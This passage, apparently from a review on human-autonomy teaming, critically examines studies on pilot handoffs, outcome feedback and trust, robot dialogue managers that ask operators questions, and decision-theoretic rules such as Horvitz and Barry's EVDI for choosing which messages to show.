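The simulation paused from time to time, and pilots answered questions about what was happening. On comprehension questions, such as which tasks the agent had recently run, they scored 0.85 out of 1 without the panel and 0.82 with it when handoffs were voluntary, but only 0.70 and 0.57 when handoffs were forced. Their radio scores were also much higher with voluntary handoffs. This is good evidence that having a say in the handoff helps pilots follow it, although pilots who have just flipped a switch are likely to remember doing so. On questions about the immediate state of the display, pilots did slightly worse with voluntary handoffs.

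Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs improve trust. Their evidence comes mainly from eye tracking, as pilots' own ratings of trust hardly changed between conditions. The researchers assumed that a pilot who trusts the agent looks less at the tasks it is running. With voluntary handoffs, pilots spent 12% to 14% of their viewing time on the fuel task while the agent ran it, compared with 18% and 33% with forced handoffs. This was the only individual measure of trust to show a statistically significant difference, and only barely. Pilots may also have looked less because they had chosen a convenient moment to hand the task over. Since the agent made mistakes, looking less was not necessarily the right response.

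The report's advice to hide information like the panel's by default in demanding flight is harder to accept. The report concludes that the panel raised workload, but its table of averages suggests the opposite. The table lists performance scores with a minus sign so that higher numbers always mean more workload. Without the minus sign, pilots scored 0.76 and 0.83 for multitasking efficiency with the panel and 0.62 and 0.64 without it. They also responded to the warning lights slightly better with the panel. These were the only two workload measures on which the panel made a significant difference, and pilots' own ratings of their workload barely changed.

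The report's text and table also conflict on questions about what would happen next. The text says the simpler display led to better answers, but the table gives 0.72 and 0.54 with the panel and 0.21 and 0.36 without it. Either the table or the interpretation is wrong, and until the laboratory resolves this, the experiment is weak support for hiding the panel. The case for voluntary handoffs does not depend on this.

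No condition tested a forced handoff with an explicit warning, such as "taking the fuel pumps in five seconds". A voluntary handoff gives the pilot both notice and a choice, so the experiment cannot show how much notice alone would help. The panel did forecast workload five seconds ahead, and a pilot might have guessed from this that a transfer was coming. But comprehension was lowest when pilots had both the panel and forced handoffs, so a forecast that the pilot must interpret is probably a poor substitute for a plain announcement.

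### Feedback on results

Showing operators how an agent's advice turned out should correct their trust in it, but a strong first impression takes many results to undo, even for an operator who counts perfectly. Suppose an operator starts out as confident as someone who has seen 19 of 20 recommendations turn out right, and so expects a 95% success rate. The agent is actually right 70% of the time. After 20 results, 14 of them right, the combined tally is 33 out of 40, so the operator expects 82.5%. After 100 results, 70 of them right, the tally is 89 out of 120, or about 74%.

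Verhagen's thesis includes an experiment, first published in 2024, in which an agent reported after each piece of advice whether it had been right. Eighty people searched a simulated disaster area with an agent called RescueBot and carried injured victims to a drop zone. They had ten minutes and could earn up to 36 points. Heavy rain fell three times, and anyone caught in it lost ten points and could not move for ten seconds. Before each storm, RescueBot advised the participant either to take shelter or to carry on. Its first and third warnings were right. The second time, it wrongly forecast light rain and advised carrying on. Afterwards it admitted the mistake, explained it and apologised.

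Verhagen compared four ways of sharing the work, with twenty people in each group. In two groups, people and RescueBot worked separately. Each could do every task in one of these groups, while in the other RescueBot cleared obstacles and the person rescued victims. In the remaining two groups, they could carry out actions together, which was faster in one and compulsory in the other. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale after each storm.

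| How the work was shared | Trust after first advice (right) | After second (wrong) | After third (right) | Correlation of trust with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, each able to do everything | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Separately, with different tasks | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Together when it was faster | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Together always | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

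The last column compares trust with the share of advice that had been right so far, which was 100%, then 50%, then 67%. Verhagen concludes that joint action helps people calibrate their trust. In the two groups that acted jointly, trust also stayed below its starting level after the third storm, which is appropriate for an agent that has been wrong one time in three.

The evidence for this is modest. All four groups ended with similar levels of trust, and they did not differ significantly at any point. The groups that acted jointly started with slightly higher trust and fell further. This strengthens the correlation but does not show that their final level of trust was more accurate.

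Participants' behaviour is more surprising. Verhagen found no significant difference between groups in how often they followed good advice and ignored bad advice. Across all four groups, the reported averages work out to 58 of 80 people following the first piece of advice, 60 following the second, which was wrong, and 68 following the third. More people followed RescueBot after its mistake than before it, although they trusted it less. This made sense because taking shelter took a few seconds, while getting caught lost them ten points, so sheltering was worthwhile even if they doubted RescueBot.

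Every participant received feedback, so the experiment cannot show what feedback added beyond seeing the rain. It also illustrates how little three results can establish. An agent that is right 90% of the time has about a 27% chance of making at least one mistake in three attempts, and an agent that is right half the time has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right. When an agent has been right in two of three attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 9% to 99%. With 67 right out of 100, the interval is roughly 57% to 76%. A display that gives "67%" in both cases hides this difference, and "2 of 3" would be less misleading.

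Results are more useful for judging a single case when they are broken down by condition. An operator who reads "Right in 37 of 40 clear-weather cases and 3 of 8 in fog" has a reason to check advice in fog, which the overall figure of 40 out of 48 does not provide. However, the fog figure is based on only eight cases.

The team may also learn late, or never, whether the agent's advice was right. In Verhagen's study, the rain fell whatever the participants did, so RescueBot could always report whether its advice had been right. But a convoy that takes the detour may never learn whether the main road was safe. A display that counts only the advice the operator followed can overstate the agent's success rate. The most discerning of the four operators compared earlier accepted 75 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so the accepted advice was right in 94% of cases, although the agent's actual success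 rate was 80%.

Joint results are just as easy to misread. That operator and the agent scored 90 out of 100 together, but a display reading "team success: 90%" would not show that ten of those points came from the operator's checking. A newcomer who stopped checking because of it would score 80. People need the separate counts that researchers use to measure reliance in order to judge the agent and the operator individually.

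A bad result can also come from a good decision. In the 2024 experiment by Kox and colleagues with the robot that left its route, people trusted the robot much less after a single failed mission than after a successful one. A display of results that also showed what the agent could have known at the time would help the operator tell bad luck from bad judgement.

### Before and after the mission

An operator in the middle of a mission has little time to sort out causes. In *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (2022), Barber, Reinerman-Jones and two colleagues, including Lyons, argue for providing some of the information outside the mission. They divide an operator's experience with an agent into training, a briefing before each mission, the mission, and a review afterwards, and observe that most work on transparency had focused on the mission.

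One example is a system that defends against small drones. It proposes responses based on the rules of engagement and the available equipment, and under certain conditions it may act by itself. Operators who do not know those conditions can find an automatic response confusing. The system also gave no reason when a response was unavailable.

Training could explain what the system is for, and a briefing could cover the conditions under which it will act alone on that day's mission. During the mission, the display could then show only which responses the rules allow against each drone, which rule decides this, and which responses will become available as the drone moves. The review would cover what the system did at particular moments. Barber and colleagues expect operators who understand the system in advance to need less explanation while they are busy.

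The review is also the natural place to show the results discussed above, because late outcomes have had time to come in and someone can work out who contributed what. It cannot help with a decision the operator has already made, but it can correct the operator's trust before the next mission. The paper describes a design and an experiment to test it, but reports no results. It also warns that operators who choose how much information to see may make their misplaced trust worse.

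### What the agent believes about the operator

Few studies have tested showing operators the agent's assessment of them. Vogl and colleagues did so with a panel that mainly showed pilots their estimated workload. Pilots showed no clear sign of rejecting it. They rated their trust in the agent about the same with and without the panel, and the panel had no significant effect on how much of the time they left tasks to the agent. The experiment had only 24 pilots, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The panel also included other information and controls, so the results do not isolate the effect of showing the estimate.

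Research on human teams suggests that such information could help. Rauffet cites findings that team members who watch each other's performance can catch lapses, especially under stress, and then offer feedback or take over some of the work. Rauffet suggests that an agent could do the same, and compares such an agent to a magic mirror that operators might ask whether they are still fit to manage the situation.

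Overload is hard to detect in experienced people because they often change strategy to protect their main task, so their performance slips only slightly before it collapses. An agent that waits for errors will warn too late, while one that relies on heart rate or pupil size has to interpret signals that vary from person to person. Both kinds of agent will sometimes judge a pilot to be overloaded when the pilot correctly feels fine.

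Whether a message attributes the problem to the tasks or to the operator may also matter. The estimate on the aviators' panel described the demands of the tasks and did not judge the pilot. "Four tasks active, two radio calls waiting" gives an operator something to check and a reason to accept help, while "You are overloaded" gives only a judgment. Operators would probably resist "your decisions have become unreliable" even more, particularly if it came with a forced handoff. None of the experiments described here compared such messages, so this is a guess. It is consistent with Verhagen's finding that people preferred more involvement in morally sensitive decisions to greater autonomy for the agent.

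Before an agent can tell an operator anything useful about their reliability, it also needs to learn from another source which of them was right when they disagreed. The operator in the earlier example rejected 20 of the agent's answers and was right to do so 15 times. An agent that assumed its own answers were correct would record 20 operator errors instead of 5. It would be counting disagreements, so the more of its mistakes an operator caught, the less reliable that operator would appear.

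## How a dialogue manager times and directs the exchange

RoboLeader's side of the conversation followed a script, and the simulation paused while the operator decided. A real convoy does not pause, and its operator may be on the radio when a message arrives, have already dealt with the hazard, or want to ask something the script leaves out. A dialogue manager has to handle all of these cases.

### A pilot asks about Denver

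In 2018 Shively, Coppin and Lachter proposed a bi-directional communications manager, a component that would handle messages in both directions between an operator and an automated system. In their example, an aircraft has to divert, the planner recommends Cheyenne, and the pilot asks, "Why not Denver?" The paper reports no test of the manager, but the example shows how much information it would need to answer even a short question.

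The pilot might want to know whether the planner considered Denver, or why it rejected Denver. The pilot might also have information that the planner lacks, or simply prefer Denver. A list of Cheyenne's merits, such as a long runway and clear weather, doesn't address any of these possibilities. The pilot needs to hear which difference between the two airports led the planner to choose Cheyenne.

To add some invented details to the example, suppose a passenger is seriously ill. Denver is closer to a suitable hospital, but the planner ranked it second because of a forecast thunderstorm. The table lists what the manager would need to track.

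| What the manager tracks | Content when the pilot asks | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Land safely and get the passenger to hospital quickly | The answer compares fuel costs |
| Plan and progress | The aircraft is turning towards Cheyenne, and Denver stays within reach for six more minutes | The answer comes too late for the pilot to choose Denver |
| Open questions | "Why not Denver?" has no answer yet | A routine weather update replaces the question on the screen, and nobody returns to it |
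| Operator's condition | The pilot is talking to air traffic control | A spoken answer drowns out the controller |

The manager waits for the radio call to end, then replies that the storm should reach Denver just before the aircraft does. If the controller has just told the pilot that the storm has turned east, this reply shows the pilot which of the planner's facts is out of date. Unlike the convoy operators, who could not correct RoboLeader's information, the pilot can report the change. The manager then passes it to the planner, which compares the airports again.

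If the planner switches from Cheyenne to Denver, the manager must withdraw the Cheyenne recommendation so that the pilot does not face two conflicting ones. It should also state the assumption behind the new plan, for example "Denver, if the storm stays east". Otherwise, if the pilot misheard the controller, a recommendation that repeats the mistake would look like independent confirmation of it.

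NASA's Ames Research Center added two-way communication to a ground station with a planner for flight diversions. *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task* describes the station, which also had features that made the planner more transparent and let the operator direct the interface. Because the station combined these features, comparing it with an ordinary one would not show how much of any benefit came from two-way communication.

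### Interrupting, waiting and answering on request

A dialogue manager has reason to act when something changes in the outside world, the plan falls behind, a decision is due, the operator asks a question or an expected reply does not come. It can then interrupt the operator, signal that a message is waiting, or keep the information until asked for it. Whether the message is worth sending is a separate calculation, based on how likely it is to improve the operator's decision.

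The best moment to send a message depends on how long the decision can wait. Suppose a convoy travelling at 30 kilometres an hour is one kilometre from a turning, so it will get there in two minutes. The operator needs 5 seconds to read a message about the turning, 20 seconds to check it and 10 seconds to order a change of route. The message can therefore wait for up to 85 seconds. The manager can use that time to look for a pause in the operator's other work and interrupt only if none comes. Since these times vary between people and situations, the manager should leave a margin.

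A blinking light or similar signal lets the operator choose when to read the message, but it adds a delay until the operator notices it. This delay hardly matters if the message can wait an hour, but if it can wait only 85 seconds, the operator may notice the signal too late.

### A robot that asks its operator for help

*Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2001) describes "collaborative control", a system in which a remotely driven robot asks its operator questions. In one demonstration, the researchers put a cardboard cat in the robot's path. The sonar detected an obstacle, so the robot stopped, sent the operator a camera image and asked whether it could drive through. The operator said yes, and the robot carried on.

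Several parts of the robot's software could generate questions at the same time. A query manager stored these in order of priority and discarded any that had expired. When the operator signalled that they were free, the manager selected the most urgent question suitable for that person.

The query manager judged suitability using a profile of the operator, which included scores for accuracy (how reliably the person answers questions) and expertise. A novice scored 30 for both, a scientist scored 50 for accuracy and 100 for expertise, and an expert scored 100 for both. Each question also had values for these two attributes. The table shows five of the ten questions, and its last column assumes that the query manager treated the questions' values as minimum scores.

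| Robot's question | Accuracy | Expertise | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My motors are stalled. Can you come over and help?" | 0 | 0 | Anyone |
| "Is this a rock?" | 0 | 50 | Scientist or expert |
| "Can I drive through?" | 50 | 50 | Scientist or expert |
| "Safeguards are currently turned off. Shall I enable it?" | 50 | 0 | Scientist or expert |
| "Stopped due to collision danger. Disable safeguards?" | 100 | 0 | Expert only |

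A wrong answer to the last question could wreck the robot, so it makes sense to ask only someone reliable. The values for "Can I drive through?" are harder to justify, since a novice can recognise a cardboard cat as well as an expert can. Fong and colleagues based the profiles on their own assumptions about each type of user, and the scores did not change with the quality of a person's answers.

The profile also recorded how often the person could take questions. If nobody was available, the robot had to keep itself safe and try to solve the problem alone. Fong and colleagues demonstrated the system in three settings, including one where an operator ran two robots and answered the more urgent question first. They did not compare the system with a robot that asked no questions.

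### When questions go wrong

Two years later, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, watched eight volunteers use the system for about an hour each. They used a handheld computer to drive the robot around a cluttered laboratory. A small indicator blinked when the robot had a question, and the volunteers had to stop driving to read and answer it. The researchers triggered some of the questions by feeding the robot false sensor readings or stalling its motors by remote control.

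Some participants stopped what they were doing whenever the indicator blinked, while others ignored it for long periods, especially when driving was difficult. Several missed questions because the time limit ran out before they noticed them. The robot kept a log of its questions, but participants rarely looked at it, even those who had seen questions disappear.

Repeated questions caused more trouble. The robot stopped and asked for a new limit whenever its battery voltage fell below a threshold. Because the voltage fluctuated as the robot turned, it sometimes asked the same question several times in a row. One participant began to assume that every new question was a repeat, and compared the questions to spam. Another began answering only when the robot would not move without a reply.

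The interruptions also affected people's answers. When the robot asked for a new temperature limit, two participants set it as high as they could, and one said this was to avoid another question. Participants had heard that the robot would suggest only values it judged safe, so they may not have seen this as a risk. Still, the robot could not tell from the number alone whether the operator had judged the temperature or wanted to avoid more interruptions.

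Fong and colleagues conclude that human help is a limited resource and suggest a dialogue manager that accounts for time and the user's preferences. Their query manager checked each question against the operator's profile but did not use the conversation's history. A manager that kept a record of the last battery question could wait until the robot finished turning, and ask again only if the voltage stayed low. It could also ask about low power and high temperature together, so the operator would stop driving only once.

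Participants could ask the robot how it was, how its current command was going and what state its systems were in. Only one did so more than once. Several said they could see from the display whether the robot had finished, and one expected the robot to raise anything important itself. Answering only on request would therefore have been a poor policy with these users, because an operator who assumes that silence means all is well will not ask about problems.

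The study was small and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the questions improved driving. It is more useful as evidence of what can go wrong when a robot asks for help, because the researchers watched people miss, misread and ignore its questions.

### Translating goals into settings

One of the eight participants said the robot's questions seemed very technical and that answering them took some knowledge of robotics. The robot asked for limits in degrees and volts, but an operator is more likely to have a view on whether finishing the job is worth some wear on the motors.

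The French company Thales proposed a translator for this problem, called COMBI, in *Enhanced dialog for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Diaz-Pineda, Gatti and colleagues, 2021). The operator states a goal, and COMBI works out flight or mission settings that serve it under current conditions. It then presents the result in the same terms as the goal. Fong and colleagues' query manager chooses questions to suit the person, whereas COMBI is meant to spare the operator technical questions. The 2021 paper reports no test of COMBI.

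In 2024, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues tested an interactive mock-up based on COMBI with six airline pilots, who averaged about 9,000 flight hours (*Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*). On a simulated flight from Marseille to Munich, bad weather required a new route or destination. Pilots ranked three goals: passenger comfort, airline profitability and the pilot's "cognitive comfort" (roughly, keeping mental load low). They could not trade away safety, which appeared on screen as a bar fixed at 100%.

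The pilots compared three versions. The first offered three routes that all put the pilot's first goal ahead of the others. The second offered a single route when the weather threat was minor and otherwise worked like the first. The third offered two routes, one that spread the losses on the other two goals as evenly as possible and one that balanced those losses against the gain on the first goal.

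These rules can lead to different routes from the same instruction. Suppose a pilot puts passenger comfort first. Route A would improve passenger comfort by 30 points and reduce profitability by 30. Route B would improve passenger comfort by 20 points and reduce profitability and cognitive comfort by 10 each. A rule that maximises the first goal leads to route A, while one that spreads the losses leads to route B. A pilot who sees only the chosen route cannot tell that translating the instruction involved a choice. The mock-up addressed this by showing each route's scores on all three goals.

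Hentati and colleagues had expected the versions modelled on closer teamwork to support better decisions. Instead, pilots rated the version with three routes the most useful overall, although all three versions scored above 5 out of 10. Pilots decided fastest with the version that could offer a single route. The researchers suggest that pilots may have accepted that route because it was the only one, even when it was not the best for them. Response time would then be a misleading measure of the manager's success, as it was for RoboLeader.

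The pilots understood passenger comfort and profitability easily but found cognitive comfort hard to assess. A translator cannot work well if the operator and the designer mean different things by a goal. A study with six pilots and a mock-up can show that a goal needs a clearer definition, but not which version leads to safer or better diversions. The pilots' trust in AI was about the same before and after the study.

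### Speaking without being asked

An agent that works closely with people has to decide what information to volunteer. *Teaming with a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir, Cooke and Myers, 2017) studied this using a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and an agent that communicated with its human teammates by text chat. *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cohen, Demir and colleagues, 2021) used a similar setup, with two people in different roles and an agent as the pilot.

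The main weakness of the agent in the earlier research was that it volunteered too little information. In a team like this, one person might need the aircraft's altitude before taking a photograph. One message is enough if the agent sends the altitude as the aircraft approaches the target. Otherwise, the person has to remember to ask while preparing the camera, and the exchange takes two messages. An agent that waits to be asked would have served Fong and colleagues' participants poorly, because they relied on the robot to raise anything important.

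In *Can we talk?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2021) tested an agent that volunteered information about once a minute. Their 24 participants, staff and students at Coventry University, watched a simplified radar screen on which coloured squares drifted towards the centre. They had to clear the squares before any collided or reached a boundary. Each person did one ten-minute trial with spoken messages, one with the same messages as text and one with no messages. The text stayed on the screen only as long as the voice would have taken to speak it.

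Participants cleared 13.74 squares a minute with speech and 13.25 without messages, a difference of about one square every two minutes. Their rate with text was in between. The researchers report the difference between speech and silence as statistically significant, but they treated ten one-minute samples from each person as separate cases, which makes a result from 24 people look more certain than it is.

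The benefit also depended on how the work was divided. Bogg and colleagues varied how much of the job the agent did across four groups of six people. When the person chose the squares and the agent cleared them, text messages worked best, at 14.48 squares a minute compared with 13.37 without messages. When the agent did everything unless the person stepped in, messages made no significant difference, because people mostly left the agent alone.

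Another group also received advice on strategy. Small squares earned more points, while large ones carried heavier penalties if they got through. The agent occasionally recommended targeting the small squares, and participants followed this riskier advice 53% of the time when it came as text and 75% when it came as speech. Bogg and colleagues warn that spoken advice may lead operators to take risks they would not normally consider.

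The result is a good reason to test spoken advice carefully, but it does not show that people trusted the advice too much. The agent made these suggestions only when every square was far from the boundary, so following them may have been sensible. The experimenters would also have had to include wrong advice to find out whether speech makes people less critical.

The study also provides little evidence about awareness. The researchers stopped each trial three times to ask about the squares, but participants left 70% of the questions unanswered, and the researchers set those results aside. Speech did not change reported workload, but ratings of how much the agent seemed like a teammate were about a third higher with speech than with text or silence, and 20 participants preferred speech. Participants could not talk back to the agent, so they were judging one that only made announcements.

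### Checking that the message got through

An operator who presses "acknowledge" has shown only that a message arrived. Pilots repeat important instructions back to air traffic controllers, which also shows whether they heard the right runway or altitude. Even a correct repetition does not prove that the pilot understood the instruction's consequences. A dialogue manager could check this kind of understanding by asking the operator what happens next, such as which road the convoy will now take, but asking after every message would soon annoy the operator.

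Operators can also misunderstand how the conversation works. One of Fong and colleagues' participants wrongly assumed that each new command would cancel the robot's earlier questions, and he could not understand why the robot often failed to do what he told it. A message such as "Waiting for your answer about the battery" would have explained the delay and shown him how to end it.

The agent's understanding needs checking too. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 32 people worked with a simulated robot that searched a building while they watched the area outside. When someone entered the area, the robot asked whether it had correctly judged who the person was and what they were doing. Participants who said no chose from three alternatives, one of which was always right.

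Participants took longer to give correct answers than wrong ones (3.8 seconds compared with 3.2 in light traffic). Wright and colleagues suggest that lack of time contributed to the wrong answers. A dialogue manager that treated a quick reply as a sign of understanding would have assigned the most confidence to the less reliable answers. The answers did not affect the simulation's outcome, so the experiment cannot show how much the corrections would have helped the robot.

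Its main purpose was to compare two communication styles. In the scheme the researchers used, a directive style is dominant and precise, while a nondirective style is friendly and tactful and encourages other people's ideas. Fifteen participants worked in the directive style and 17 in the nondirective style. Each completed one mission with light traffic and one with heavy traffic.

The directive and nondirective groups did not differ significantly in trust, situation awareness, overall workload ratings or the number of correct answers to the robot. In heavy traffic, the nondirective group took an average of 6.0 seconds to identify dangerous people, compared with 4.0 seconds for the directive group. This difference was significant, but it was one of many comparisons. The researchers had too few participants for reliable significance tests on the identification tasks, so they relied on the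 size of the differences. They also report two averages, 49.4% and 60.0%, for the share of people the nondirective group identified correctly in heavy traffic.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence both for choosing a directive robot and for concluding that style has no effect on trust, since a study of this size could miss a moderate difference. The researchers think the two styles may have differed in how much feedback they gave, as well as in tone. Culture may also matter. They cite a 2009 study by Rau and colleagues in which Chinese participants were more willing to accept suggestions from a robot that communicated implicitly, while German participants were less willing.

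Language models remove one limit of the early systems, their restricted vocabulary. In 2001 Fong and colleagues avoided natural language and limited the robot's vocabulary to driving and obstacles, whereas a pilot can now ask a language model the Denver question in any words. The main problems in their 2003 study were that the robot interrupted at bad moments and repeated questions that people had just answered, which better wording would not have solved. To avoid the same mistakes, a language model needs a record of the conversation and of the operator's other tasks.

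CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a later study by the EU-funded JARVIS project in which, between 29 September and 30 October 2025, 21 commercial pilots tested an assistant developed by Collins Aerospace with Boeing. One question was how much pilots need to know about the AI in the system. To measure what free conversation adds, such a study would have to keep the flight events and message timing the same and vary only whether pilots could use their own words.

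Free conversation also makes it more important to check the agent's understanding. When a pilot picks "storm no longer affects Denver" from a menu, the planner receives exactly that. If the pilot says "the storm's gone", the agent has to work out whether this refers to Denver, Cheyenne or the route between them. It should state its interpretation before the planner uses it, so that the pilot can correct it while the plane can still reach Denver.

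## Selecting messages by their value to the decision

Once a dialogue manager has found a good moment to speak, it still has to decide whether the message is worth the operator's time. Under decision theory, it should show the message when the expected improvement in the operator's decision outweighs the delay and the demand on the operator's attention.

### A road that may be blocked

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a road that may be blocked. Diverting loses 20 units, driving into a block loses 100, and reading a message from the agent loses 3. Continuing has a lower expected loss than diverting as long as the chance of a block is below 0.2, because 0.2 × 100 equals the 20 lost by diverting. The operator puts the chance at 0.1 and continues.

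If the agent has better information and estimates 0.4, continuing has an expected loss of 40. If the agent shows the estimate, the operator diverts, which reduces the expected loss by 40 - 20 - 3 = 17. If the agent estimates 0.15, the operator would continue with or without the message, so the agent doesn't send it. The table adds two less obvious cases.

| Operator's estimate | Agent's estimate | Decision without message | Decision with message | Saving from showing it |
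|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Continue | Divert | 40 - 20 - 3 = 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | Continue | Continue | -3 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | Continue | Divert | 22 - 20 - 3 = -1 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | Divert | Continue | 20 - 5 - 3 = 12 |

In the third case, the message would improve the decision, but not by enough to justify reading it. An operator who starts at 0.1 should therefore see the agent's estimate only if it is above 0.23. In the last case, the valuable message is good news, and a filter that passes on only warnings would withhold it.

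### A formula from mission control

Horvitz and Barry developed the rule in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995) for NASA flight engineers in Houston who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. If something looked wrong while an engine was firing, an engineer had to decide whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the engine, but stopping early could leave the Shuttle short of the speed it needed. The computer already had the sensor readings, so the main drawback of displaying another one was that it might slow or confuse the engineer.

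Their most general measure is the expected value of displayed information, or EVDI. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

EVDI(e) = Σᵢ P(Aᵢ given E + e) × U(Aᵢ, E + e) - Σᵢ P(Aᵢ given E) × U(Aᵢ, E)

where U(Aᵢ, E) = Σⱼ P(Hⱼ given all evidence) × u(Aᵢ, Hⱼ, t(E))

| Term | Meaning | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| E | What the display already shows | The map |
| e | The extra item that the agent might show | "Chance of a block: 0.4" |
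| Aᵢ | Each action the operator might take | Continue or divert |
| Hⱼ | Each possible state of the world | Blocked or clear |
| P(Aᵢ given E) | Chance that the operator takes an action after seeing E | Certain to continue |
| P(Hⱼ given all evidence) | Chance of each state, using everything the agent knows | 0.4 blocked, 0.6 clear |
| t(E) | Time the operator needs to review E | A few seconds |
| u | Value of an action in a given state after that delay | -100 for continuing into a block |

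In the formula, the operator acts on what the display shows, but the agent judges the likely result using all its evidence. Without the message, the operator continues, and the expected value is -40. The message leads the operator to divert, which raises the expected value to -23, including the penalty for reading the message. The difference is 17, as before.

Horvitz and Barry also define a simpler measure, the expected value of revealed information (EVRI). They assume that the operator makes the best decision an expert could make from the displayed evidence, and they leave out reading time. EVRI is zero if the item does not change that decision. A further version, net EVRI, accounts for the delay.

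EVRI can also be negative, because showing part of the evidence can be worse than showing none. Suppose one reading shows a pressure drop in an engine, and another shows that the pressure sensor has failed. Displaying only the pressure drop could lead an engineer to stop a healthy engine. Comparing every combination of readings would be thorough but quickly becomes impractical, so Horvitz and Barry suggest evaluating items one at a time or in predefined groups. An item-by-item search can miss two readings that are useful only together.

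### What NASA built

NASA's Vista-II, which went into service at mission control in 1993, used a simpler rule. It calculated the probabilities of possible faults from live sensor data. Barry, Horvitz and colleagues explain in *Vista Goes Online* that the system replaced a summary of the diagnosis with a detailed list when the probability of any fault passed a threshold. Engineers could change the threshold or select a display themselves.

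A probability threshold does not take the decision into account, so it can include a likely fault that calls for no change of action and exclude an unlikely one that may justify stopping the engine. Vista-II recommended actions by expected value but did not use EVRI to choose what to display.

It also had an "auto-freeze" setting, which stopped updating the diagnosis once a fault became probable enough. Some faults are easiest to recognise when they first appear and later resemble something else. Freezing the display preserves a correct early diagnosis, but it also hides the evidence that would correct a wrong one.

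Barry and colleagues report that the model's settings worked extremely well in rigorous tests, but they give no figures. Horvitz and Barry then used EVRI in a prototype of the next version, Vista-III, to highlight important readings in colour. This is a cautious use of the measure, because a reading that the system undervalues stays on the screen. Horvitz and Barry describe experts and trainees as enthusiastic, but report no comparison of engineers' decisions with and without the highlighting.

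### If the agent's estimates are wrong

The rule depends on accurate estimates. Suppose the roads that the agent rates at 0.4 are blocked only 10% of the time. The message still persuades the operator to divert, at a total cost of 23, when continuing would have cost 10 on average. The message therefore adds 13 to the average cost, although the agent expected it to save 17.

Filtering makes this kind of error more common among the messages that operators see. If the agent's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, those that are too high are more likely to pass 0.23 and reach an operator who planned to continue. The estimates shown to operators can then be too high on average, even if the agent's estimates as a whole are not.

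The operator may also know something the agent does not, as in the earlier example where engineers had already removed the bomb. EVDI is calculated as if the agent's evidence were complete, so it leaves out the benefit of a message that prompts the operator to correct the agent. Horvitz and Barry recognised the problem and wanted later systems to assess when a person was likely to have better insight than the computer.

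The agent must also estimate what the operator already believes. If it wrongly assumes that the operator will continue, it wastes 3 on an unnecessary message. The opposite mistake is worse, because the agent withholds a message worth 17. With an estimate of 0.4, the agent should send the message if there is more than a 15% chance that the operator plans to continue, because 0.15 × 20 equals the 3 lost by reading it. When the stakes are high, an agent that is unsure what the operator plans should therefore lean towards sending the message.

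For Vista, experts who trained flight engineers modeled what trainees would believe after seeing particular readings. They started with the expert model and removed distinctions that trainees did not yet make. This took so much work that Horvitz and Barry recommended EVDI mainly for training and the simpler EVRI for live monitoring, where the engineers were experts.

### Learning when to advise

A system can ask people what they believe first, instead of guessing. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2023) did this with 1,096 online participants. Each participant estimated how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to violate the terms of pretrial release. After each estimate, a policy determined whether to show an algorithm's estimate, which the participant could use to revise their own.

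The researchers trained the policy on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment. It learned to recognise when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth than the person. They compared it with giving no advice, always giving advice and giving advice at random. A fifth group received perfectly timed advice, which was possible only because the researchers already knew what each defendant had done.

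| Advice | Correctly shown or withheld | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| Learned policy | 74.1% | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Perfect timing | 100% | 0.653 | 0.825 |

The learned policy beat constant advice on both scores, but by different amounts. The linear score, which is 1 minus the error, rewards exaggeration. If a defendant has a 30% chance of breaking the terms, an honest estimate of 30% earns 0.58 on average, while an estimate of zero earns 0.70. The quadratic score subtracts the square of the error instead, so honest estimates do best on average.

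Participants who always saw the algorithm's advice almost stopped giving estimates of zero, which the algorithm never gave. Participants with the learned policy gave them 11% of the time, which may explain some of their advantage on the linear score. On the quadratic score, a fairer measure, their gain over constant advice was only 0.011, and the algorithm alone, at 0.801, still did better than they did.

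The policy also changed which mistakes people made. Noti and Chen counted estimates above 30% as high risk. Participants with the learned policy wrongly rated 23% of compliant defendants as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke the terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. Among 1,000 defendants, 300 of whom break the terms, the learned policy would lead to about 160 false alarms and 154 misses, compared with about 266 and 125 under constant advice. The learned policy produces fewer errors overall, but if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, constant advice does slightly better.

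The policy was designed to produce accurate estimates and did not account for how much worse some errors are than others. A designer would need to include this in the blocked-road example, where continuing into a block is much worse than an unnecessary detour. Asking for an initial judgement every time also takes effort that an operator under time pressure may not be able to spare.

### Learning from people's errors

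*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of showing information as people's expected error rate without it minus their expected error rate with it. It estimates both rates from the decisions of different people who judged the same cases. Its policy shows information in cases where the difference is positive. If there is a limit on how often it can do so, it chooses those cases where the difference is largest.

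This method does not need a separate model of what people believe or whether they accept advice, because the error rates reflect both. But those rates describe an average person, and the operator may differ from the average. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a tool that instead learns which form of support suits each individual.

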